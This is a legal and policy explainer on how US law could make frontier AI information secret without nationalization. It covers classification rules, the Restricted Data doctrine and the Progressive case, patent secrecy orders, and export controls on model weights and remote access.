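# Legal Routes to Secrecy for Frontier AI Without Nationalization

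## Who can make AI information secret under US law

Government secrecy in the United States rests mostly on classification. An authorized official decides that releasing certain information would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may then see it. Most classified information originates inside the government, as war plans and intelligence reports do. But frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, come from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build them mostly with private money. The companies also hold the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with the model's code and enough computing power can use to run the model.

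The government still wants these models guarded. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential directive told agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. In August, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) acknowledged that the private sector contributes critical capabilities "that the government does not possess". This creates a legal difficulty because the government owns very little of frontier AI, and officials ordinarily cannot classify what it neither owns nor controls.

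### The ownership test

The current rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Obama signed. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

1. The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, as do officials whom the president designates or to whom one of these has delegated it in writing.
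2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or has it under its control.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Much information about advanced AI would meet the third condition, because the categories include cryptology, the development of weapons of mass destruction, and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Information about a model that is good at breaking into computers would easily meet the fourth. The second condition keeps a private laboratory's work out of reach, and the order repeats this limit by defining "information" as knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An official therefore has no power under this order to classify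 a company's new training method, even if the official thinks it is dangerous.

Much then depends on the meaning of "control". President Clinton's order, which Obama's 2009 order replaced, defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information, or of that agency's successor, to regulate access to it, so the information had to start with an agency. The 2009 order does not define the term. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a contract giving an agency a say over who sees a company's data puts the data under government control. This argument is a stretch for weights that a company trained on its own account, but more plausible for a model it adapted at an agency's request.

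A company that is a federal contractor, licensee or grantee has a further duty. If it originates information that it believes needs classification, it must protect the information and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The penalties in the White House order apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not to companies without such ties to the government. They range from a reprimand to loss of access to classified information.

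Obama also barred some uses of classification. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". That clause would probably protect a study of why neural networks learn, but not a study of how to make a model find flaws in military software. Officials may, however, classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the ordinary test for classification. For example, an agency might classify its own comparison of published findings on several models' hacking skills, while the findings themselves stayed public.

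The order is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office submitted its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) to President Trump under the order's terms in August 2025. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), Lauren Harper writes that classification is governed almost exclusively by executive order and that the executive branch makes too many secrets with too little oversight. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing classification over into a new document. White House officials also promised in their August strategy to roll back over-classification that needlessly keeps experts out of national security work.

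The classification rules are set by executive order, so a president can rewrite them without Congress, as Obama did with Clinton's. The obvious change would be to broaden the definition of control. That would let officials classify more information, but the government would still need another law to compel a company with no contract, license or grant to comply.

### Fundamental research

A second policy protects open science, but it helps AI companies less than its name suggests. President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in 1985, while the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source of the leakage. Under the directive, the products of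 fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification, and it must decide whether classification is needed before it awards the grant or contract. It may add no other restrictions unless a statute provides for them.

In Reagan's directive, fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily restrict. The directive covers fundamental research only when it has federal funding and takes place at colleges, universities and laboratories. It therefore covers a university group studying a model under a federal grant, but not a frontier developer training a proprietary model with investors' money.

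Later administrations kept the policy. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (2001), the national security adviser wrote that it "shall remain in effect" during a review of export controls. In a 2010 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Under Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when fundamental research needs control. The university association COGR (2025) reported that the Defense Department had reaffirmed the directive in guidance cleared for release that August. Under the guidance, program managers presume that work funded from the department's basic research budget and applied research done on a campus are both fundamental.

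### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Nuclear weapons information is a major exception to the ownership test. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (the material that fuels bombs and reactors), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. The definition applies regardless of who owns or produced the data. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale 1979) explains that such information is secret from the moment it exists, so the government need not show that anyone ever classified it or that it leaked from an agency. Obama left these rules unchanged in 2009, and the Act still governs Restricted Data.

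The government tested the idea against free speech in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the federal district court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent it to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

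A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts almost never allow one. The Supreme Court left a very narrow exception for national security in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), giving the sailing dates of troopships as an example. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court applied a heavy presumption against such orders and let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices would have allowed an order only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation.

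Judge Robert Warren found that the government had met even that test. On March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial, that barred the defendants from publishing or disclosing the Restricted Data in the manuscript. They could print the rest of the article. Morland argued that all his information was already public. Warren relied on affidavits, including one from the physicist Hans Bethe, and found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that did not appear in the open literature. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article. He granted the injunction because the article could help a medium-sized nation build one faster, and because a wrong decision against the magazine could be corrected later, unlike a nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no specific statute had covered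 them.

No appeals court ruled on the case. The defendants asked Warren to reconsider, and a second opinion, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records their argument that "the secret is out" because the three key concepts had become public. Other newspapers then printed the information. The government abandoned the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

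On balance, the ruling is weak support for a general power to stop AI developers from publishing, though how much it would help the government is open to dispute. Warren wrote that the harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, and his reasoning about lost time would fit a fast-moving technology well. The Federation of American Scientists told him that similar disputes could arise in other fields, such as recombinant DNA. But he also called the existence of a specific statute a "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers, and Congress has created no equivalent of Restricted Data for AI. The ruling was also only one trial judge's preliminary order, which binds no other court, and it failed in practice once other people worked out the same facts. It is also unclear whether publishing weights would count as speech, though some courts have treated computer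 source code as speech in disputes over export rules.

### What a developer holds

A frontier developer has several kinds of information that officials might want to keep from a rival state or the public, and the ownership test applies to them differently.

| What the developer holds | Why officials might want it secret | When the government could claim to own or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever copies them has the model | When the company trains or adapts a version for an agency |
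| Training methods | A rival could build an equal model sooner | When an agency pays for the research |
| Evaluation results | They show what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks | When an agency runs or commissions the tests |
| Incident reports | They may describe weaknesses that others could exploit | When an agency writes the report or adds its own findings |
| Customers' uses | A military user's questions can reveal its plans | When the customer is a defense or intelligence agency |

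Incident reports are a harder case. If a company reports a break-in to an agency, officials control the copy they receive and the analysis they add to it, but this does not obviously make the company's own log of the event classified.

Evaluation results can also fall under the nuclear exception. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon, and the model gives a correct and unpublished answer. Under the born-classified theory, that answer is Restricted Data even though a private company paid for the test and no official has read the result.

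### Trade secrets and nationalization

Frontier developers already keep many secrets. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and lets the company sue people who steal or leak it. The company can still disclose the information at any time, for example by publishing its model weights.

Under legal secrecy, the owner of information can no longer choose freely whether to share it, and must either stay silent or ask permission first. The public may notice little difference if a company was already keeping the information private. The restriction affects the people the company would otherwise have told, such as a foreign engineer on its staff, a customer abroad, or an outside safety researcher.

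Nationalization, meaning government ownership or direct takeover of a company or its assets, would solve the ownership problem. Weights that the government owned would meet the second condition of the 2009 order, and an official could classify them immediately if the other three conditions were met. Without a takeover, the government needs another legal basis for imposing secrecy on the company, such as a patent application, an export, a contract or a foreign investor.

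### Four questions and five agencies

These holds differ a great deal in strength, and four questions bring the differences out:

1. What triggers the secrecy?
2. What information does it hide?
3. From whom does it hide the information?
4. Can the company refuse, or appeal?

Ordinary classification begins when an official decides to classify information that the government owns, commissioned or controls. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see that information or any new documents derived from it. A company can usually avoid this by declining government work. An authorized holder may challenge a classification within the agency and then before an interagency panel, but the president can overturn the panel's decision, and the White House order on classification gives no one a right to enforce its terms in court.

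No agency has a general power to make AI secret. Five of them hold most of the narrower powers:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, licenses exports of commercial technology that also has military uses.
- The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), in the State Department, licenses exports of weapons and of the technical data behind them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, it helps to run classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
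- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether companies and their staff may handle classified information, and sets terms for companies with foreign owners.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury Department chairs, reviews foreign investments in American companies and can attach security conditions to them.

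## Patent secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials issue a secrecy order, which blocks a patent and forbids disclosure of the invention, even if the government did not fund the invention and has no rights in it. The ordinary classification rules do not give officials this power over private information. But they can issue an order only after somebody applies for a patent. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for explaining publicly how the invention works. Foreign governments can read that explanation too, and *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) describes patent filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

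Congress first allowed patent secrecy orders in 1917, for wartime only, and revived them in 1940. The Department of Defense proposed a permanent law in 1951, which Congress passed as the Invention Secrecy Act. The Act is now in sections 181 to 188 of the U.S. Code's patent title, in the chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

### From application to order

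The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every patent application. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, this includes provisional applications, which inventors file to secure an early filing date. Examiners with security clearances look for subjects on the Patent Security Category Review List, which the defense agencies supply. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2020) cites a declassified 1971 version that included solar photovoltaic generators, computer-aided design and the rapid production of photographic prints. The current list is classified, so an AI company cannot check in advance whether it includes training methods.

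The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, which it usually does if a federal employee or contractor made the invention on government work. If it does, the head of the interested agency needs only to believe that publication "might" harm national security, and the Commissioner of Patents must then issue the order.

If the invention is purely private, the Commissioner first decides whether publication might do harm, and if so opens the application to the defense agencies. These are the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy (which inherited the role from the Atomic Energy Commission) and others the president has designated, such as Homeland Security. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment. If any of these agencies concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order, known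 in the field as a "John Doe" order. Private inventors therefore get an extra stage of review and a slightly stricter test, but the agency that wants secrecy still decides whether the invention meets that test.

While an order lasts, the USPTO will neither publish the application nor grant the patent, though the examiner still assesses whether the invention is patentable. The office keeps the file in a locked vault and off its electronic filing system (USPTO, *Secrecy and License to Export*, 2026). The reference article *Invention Secrecy Act* quotes the standard notice to applicants, which forbids them to disclose the subject matter, including unpublished details, to anyone who did not already know of it, even their own employees.

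An order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner must renew it whenever the sponsoring agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, orders last until a year after hostilities end, and in a national emergency, until six months after it ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force without yearly renewal until 1979. The Commissioner may rescind an order once the agency reports that disclosure would no longer do harm. One application for a cipher machine, filed in 1936, was not patented until 2000.

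Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention without permission risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the owner loses both the patent and any claim to compensation. Section 187 exempts officials who act within their authority, and section 188 lets the agencies write rules and delegate their powers.

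Inventors cannot avoid the screening by filing abroad first. Section 184 requires a license to file a foreign application for an invention made in the United States until six months after the American filing. The American application also counts as a request for the license. Filing abroad without a license can bring the same criminal penalties and bar an American patent, though the USPTO can grant a retroactive license for a genuine mistake.

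An applicant who objects to an order can ask the USPTO to rescind it, change it or permit a particular disclosure. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency, which decides. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive five petitions a year to rescind orders and 20 to modify them or permit disclosure. The owner can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent attorney Hansen (2026) points out in *Your patent sucks* that the Act offers no way to ask a court to lift the order.

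### Types of order and how often agencies use them

The USPTO issues three types of order, which leave the applicant different amounts of freedom:

- **Type 1** covers technical data that export rules already restrict. The applicant may use the data widely and seek patents in certain countries, but may not publish or disclose it in a way that would amount to an unlawful export.
- **Type 2** covers applications that contain classified information, which the applicant must handle like any other classified material.
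- **Type 3**, the general secrecy order, covers everything else and comes with no standing permit to share the invention.

A private AI training method would probably receive a Type 3 order, or a Type 1 order if export rules already covered it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures up to fiscal year 2024. For 2025, Hansen gives the number of orders in force and of new John Doe orders. The other two numbers come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since then, and they match the change in the total exactly.

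| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The number of secrecy orders in force has grown for two decades because agencies renew most orders and rescind few. The Federation of American Scientists counted 4,942 at the end of fiscal 2006 and 5,792 at the end of 2018. Agencies rescinded 77 orders in 2018, but the Patent Office told the Federation that it had no record of any of those inventions later receiving a patent.

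The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy, which sponsored 168 of the new orders, and the Air Force, which sponsored 113. None of that year's orders applied to private inventors. Orders on private inventors, known as John Doe orders, are very rare today. USPTO (2026) reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, or one John Doe order for every 26,000 applications. But in 1991, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders, in fields that included lasers, semiconductors and software. Nothing in the Act would stop agencies from returning to that level.

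### Two cryptography orders in 1978

The best-known John Doe disputes concerned cryptography, which was then spreading from government agencies into universities and business. In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for a device for encrypting computer data. The NSA had requested the order. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly and to federal officials, and the government lifted the order in June.

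The same spring, Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received an order on the "Phasorphone", a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that they had developed with their own money. They took their case to the press, and the NSA had the order lifted that October. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. He said that officials had disagreed about the Nicolai order and that he had chosen to err on the side of national security.

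Publicity ended both orders within months, without a court ruling. Publicity may not work for every inventor, since Davida had his university's support and both devices appealed to a public interest in privacy. In the 1980s the NSA turned to voluntary review of cryptography papers.

### Compensation and the courts

Section 183 lets the owner claim compensation for harm from the order and for any government use of the invention. The right to claim for harm begins when the USPTO tells the owner that it would grant the patent if there were no order. The sponsoring agency may settle the claim in full. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest.

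Courts have allowed such claims but made them hard to win. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), which concerned a method of evading radar, an appeals court rejected the government's argument that the inventor could not sue until it lifted the order, and held that a court could hear the case behind closed doors. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing, lost licensing deals and blocked demonstrations could count as damage, but after a trial the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence of loss was speculative. An inventor who may not show an invention to customers will struggle to prove what they would have paid for it. *Hornback v. United States* (1994) held that owners must use section 183 and cannot claim instead that the government took their property in breach of the Constitution.

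The Air Force placed two secrecy orders on Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic's defense against heat-seeking missiles, and in 2014 the couple sued under the First and Fifth Amendments. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before trial. The settlement left open whether a John Doe order is an unconstitutional prior restraint, though the Federation of American Scientists (2013) had judged these orders particularly vulnerable to that challenge.

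### What secrecy does to later invention

Two economic studies suggest that secrecy orders slow later work. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) examines the Second World War program, in which the Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, it issued them on between a quarter and a third of applications. At the end of November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, and most of those it kept concerned nuclear energy.

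Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms that had received orders on a high share of their wartime applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Most of the effect came from small firms and firms without government research contracts.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. The 1944 and 1946 editions included about 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. The gap had closed by 1949.

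Patents that stayed secret longer also led to less later work. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* summarizes Gross's comparison of secret patents filed in 1945, which were soon made public, with those filed in 1940 or 1941. Later applications were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite the 1945 patents, relative to ordinary patents of the same age and field. Yet the program hid sensitive technology. New terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared elsewhere until the war ended.

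Patent records cannot show whether the affected firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross leans toward the first explanation, because large firms reacted less even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. The second possibility matters more for AI, because frontier developers are used to keeping their methods to themselves. Officials who discussed a peacetime program in August 1945 were already worried that it would lead inventors to hide their work.

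De Rassenfosse and his co-authors studied the 1951 Act itself. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders, which lasted 4.1 years on average. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they studied citations to the older public patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched these with similar older patents that had led to public inventions. Both groups had received the same number of citations before the orders began.

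The main comparison used orders that lasted more than three years. While these were in force, the older patents behind secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations than the matched patents, against an average of 3.31, a drop of 41 percent. When de Rassenfosse and colleagues counted citations up to five years after publication, the gap was 45 percent, so the lost work did not return quickly. The loss was greatest among inventors far away, while US government agencies kept building on the secret research.

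This study is the better evidence for peacetime because it measures what happened during the secrecy and compares it with ordinary disclosure. But the matching may miss differences between the inventions agencies chose to hide and those they did not. The study also leaves out orders that were never lifted, and only 18 of the 725 secret patents in the matched sample belonged to the main class for computers and data processing. The size of the effect could be quite different in AI, where several labs often work on the same idea and may soon rediscover a hidden one.

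### One training method, two labs

Suppose a lab finds a way to halve the computing power needed to train a frontier model and applies for a patent before publishing. An examiner finds the subject on the category list, the Commissioner lets the defense agencies inspect the application, and the NSA requests a Type 3 order. Once the order is issued, the lab must cancel its paper and needs a permit before it can explain the method to a new engineer, a cloud provider or an outside safety researcher.

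Staff who already know the method can probably keep using it. Gross considers internal use the only way a firm can still profit from a secret invention, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that inventors can lose even the right to use their inventions. Selling access to the finished model should be safe if its answers do not reveal the method. Releasing the weights and code would be riskier.

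If a second lab makes the same discovery but files no patent application, no examiner sees its method, so no official can issue an order under the Act. The lab may publish if no other law forbids it, and it commits no crime under the Act if it does so without knowing of the first lab's order. Even after the second lab publishes, the first must stay silent until the agency agrees to lift its order. Without a patent, however, the second lab has no monopoly, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that trade secrecy does not protect against independent invention or reverse engineering.

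### How much of frontier AI the Act can reach

This example supports the objection that the Act hardly applies to frontier AI, because labs don't have to file patent applications. They also have good reasons not to, since a patent would disclose the method to competitors, and a lab would find it hard to prove that a rival had used the method inside a private data center. A patent application also wouldn't ordinarily include a model's weights, evaluation results or incident reports, so the Act could mainly be used to restrict disclosure of training methods.

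But AI companies do seek some patents. Google first applied for one on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in May 2017. OpenAI has obtained patents on ways of generating and editing text and code. Such applications give officials a chance to impose secrecy orders, though often only a short time to do so. Google's researchers published the transformer in June 2017, so officials would have had to issue an order within weeks to keep the design secret.

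An agency that pays a lab to develop a method and acquires rights in it can obtain a secrecy order under the easier test, as agencies regularly do with military contractors' inventions. On balance, the objection is right about privately funded research that a lab keeps to itself, but it becomes weaker as labs do more work for defense agencies.

Congress could extend the Act. In 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on a proposal from the House of Representatives to allow secrecy orders for "economic security" as well as national security. Companies and lawyers' groups replied that this would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system, and Congress did not adopt the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the existing Act as a precedent for restricting dangerous AI research. The Act is a precedent for silencing private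 inventors, but a general restriction on research would also have to cover work that nobody tries to patent.

No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the yearly figures are not broken down by technology, and inventors can go to prison for describing what an order covers. The figures are broken down by sponsoring agency. The NSA, which would probably be the agency most interested in an AI method for breaking codes or attacking computers, sponsored two new orders in fiscal 2024 and none in the previous four years.

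## Export rules on sharing AI technology with foreign nationals

Export law applies to a lab even if it never files a patent application. The main rules for commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under these rules, an engineer in California can "export" a training method by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

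### Jurisdiction, the control list and end uses

The rules apply to items "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include everything in the United States, everything of American origin anywhere in the world, and some products that foreign companies make with American technology. A frontier model that an American company trains in Texas is therefore subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The government does not have to own the model or designate it first.

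Most items subject to the EAR can go to most countries without a license. When a company does need one, it is usually because the item is on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a control number, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry gives the reasons for control, and these determine which destinations require a license. BIS can list an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent entry. Items not on the list are labeled EAR99.

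Even an EAR99 item needs a license if the exporter knows it is going to certain users or uses, such as Chinese or Russian military intelligence. BIS can also privately require a named company to get a license for specified exports by sending it an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026 about two of its models. Unlike classification, export rules bind even a company that declines all government work, and that company can only apply for a license, which BIS may refuse.

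### When a conversation is an export

The EAR restrict "technology", which University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can be a formula, a manual, training or working knowledge. A method for training a model easily fits this definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of the two Anthropic models, says that weights probably fit it too, because the weights and the architecture together are the entire working model.

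It is less clear whether the EAR covers evaluation results. Information that is not "technology" falls outside the EAR, and a model's score on a hacking test doesn't help anyone build or run the model. A detailed account of how testers got the model to break into a network might count as "technology".

A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares technology or source code in speech or writing. Section 734.13 treats a release inside the United States as a deemed export, meaning an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The arms-export rules are stricter because they count every country where the person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

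Object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, is exempt from the deemed-export rule. A lab may give a compiled program to a foreign employee in its own office, but emailing the same program to another country is an ordinary export.

Who counts as a foreign person depends on citizenship and immigration status. American citizens are not foreign persons. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, the rule also does not apply to lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) or to protected individuals under immigration law, including refugees. Engineers on temporary work visas are foreign persons, however long they have worked at the lab.

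### Published material and fundamental research

Two exclusions remove much AI research from the rules. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. BIS still controls some published encryption software and files that let a machine produce a gun, but it has no similar exception for AI. Authors who intend to publish a manuscript or algorithm may also send it to foreign co-authors and reviewers beforehand.

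Section 734.8 excludes from the EAR technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Unlike Reagan's 1985 directive, this exclusion does not depend on federal funding, so a company's research team can qualify. But the researchers must be free to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Once a company decides to keep a result to itself, the result becomes subject to the EAR, so BIS can control more of frontier labs' research as the labs grow more secretive.

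The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a lab lends its closed weights to a foreign safety researcher, the resulting paper may be exempt from the rules, but the weights are still subject to them. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper to government review keep the exclusion if they publish in line with the review's outcome. A published patent application is also outside the EAR unless a secrecy order covers it.

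### The rise and removal of 4E091

BIS briefly had a control designed for frontier models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created control number 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

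4E091 did not cover open weights, because export controls generally exclude published technology. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights, although this would also have made them available to the foreign rivals that BIS was worried about.

BIS also extended the control to weights that companies trained abroad in data centers with controlled American chips, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule also in effect restricted what cloud companies could offer Chinese developers, because it presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export of a 4E091 model.

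Companies were due to comply by May 15, 2025. That month BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and its under secretary told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But on August 17, 2026, the official text of the regulations still contained the provision on foreign-made weights, with its reference to 4E091. Many writers, including in the Harvard Law Review essay, are therefore legally wrong to treat the rule as gone since May 2025.

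BIS removed the regulations on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) "formally rescinds" them and states that the government had never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was also removed. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the definition of "model weights" among the other deletions.

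The control list now has no entry written for model weights, so closed weights are presumably EAR99 unless some other entry covers them. But they are still subject to the EAR, and BIS could write a new entry or send another letter.

### Is remote use an export?

Most people who use a frontier model never receive a copy of it. They type a prompt, and a computer in a data center sends back an answer. For years BIS held that comparable services were not exports, a position it developed in three advisory opinions.

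In cloud and grid computing, customers store data or run programs on somebody else's machines. BIS (2009) decided that supplying the computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. In January 2011 it issued a second opinion, on cloud computing and deemed exports. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) points out that these two opinions covered a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the customer instead of the cloud provider. The third opinion, BIS (2014), concerned online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014) summarized the result as meaning that such access does not export the software to the user.

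The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this position holds only if foreign users cannot download the software and do not otherwise receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

By this reasoning, prompting a model is not an export, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

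The Commerce Department could answer that prompting reveals more than it seems to. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. But engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS still leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule. The comparison is a good one, and the essay has the stronger argument under the rule's current text.

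The same essay also describes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. The theory would cover an answer explaining how to build a controlled machine tool, but not a translation or a recipe, so it is weak support for cutting foreigners off from a whole model.

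In November 2026, BIS narrowed its position on remote use but did not abandon it. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The rule restricts the sale and transfer of chips, mainly affects Chinese companies that rent them to train models, and leaves open whether a prompt is an export.

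### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle how the law treats remote access. The 2018 law does not explicitly address it, and in December 2025 Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a bill to close what they saw as a gap, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed its own version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

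The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as it regulates exports, with licenses and penalties. The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Access through negligence would count, although the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, in a classified setting if necessary, but would not need their approval.

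The definition could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco who sends prompts to a model in an Oregon data center, because it is not limited to chips or to people abroad. That would give the department the clear authority over prompts that it now lacks.

The bill has not become law. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill's last action as its arrival in the Senate on January 13, 2026, where it went to the Banking Committee. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

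### A Canadian researcher in San Francisco

Suppose a Canadian on a temporary work visa joins a frontier lab in San Francisco and opens the unpublished weights of its newest model. She is a foreign person, and the file probably reveals technology to her, so the lab has made a deemed export to Canada. The lab needs no license as long as the weights are EAR99. If BIS listed them and required a license for Canada, the lab would have to obtain one before she opened the file again.

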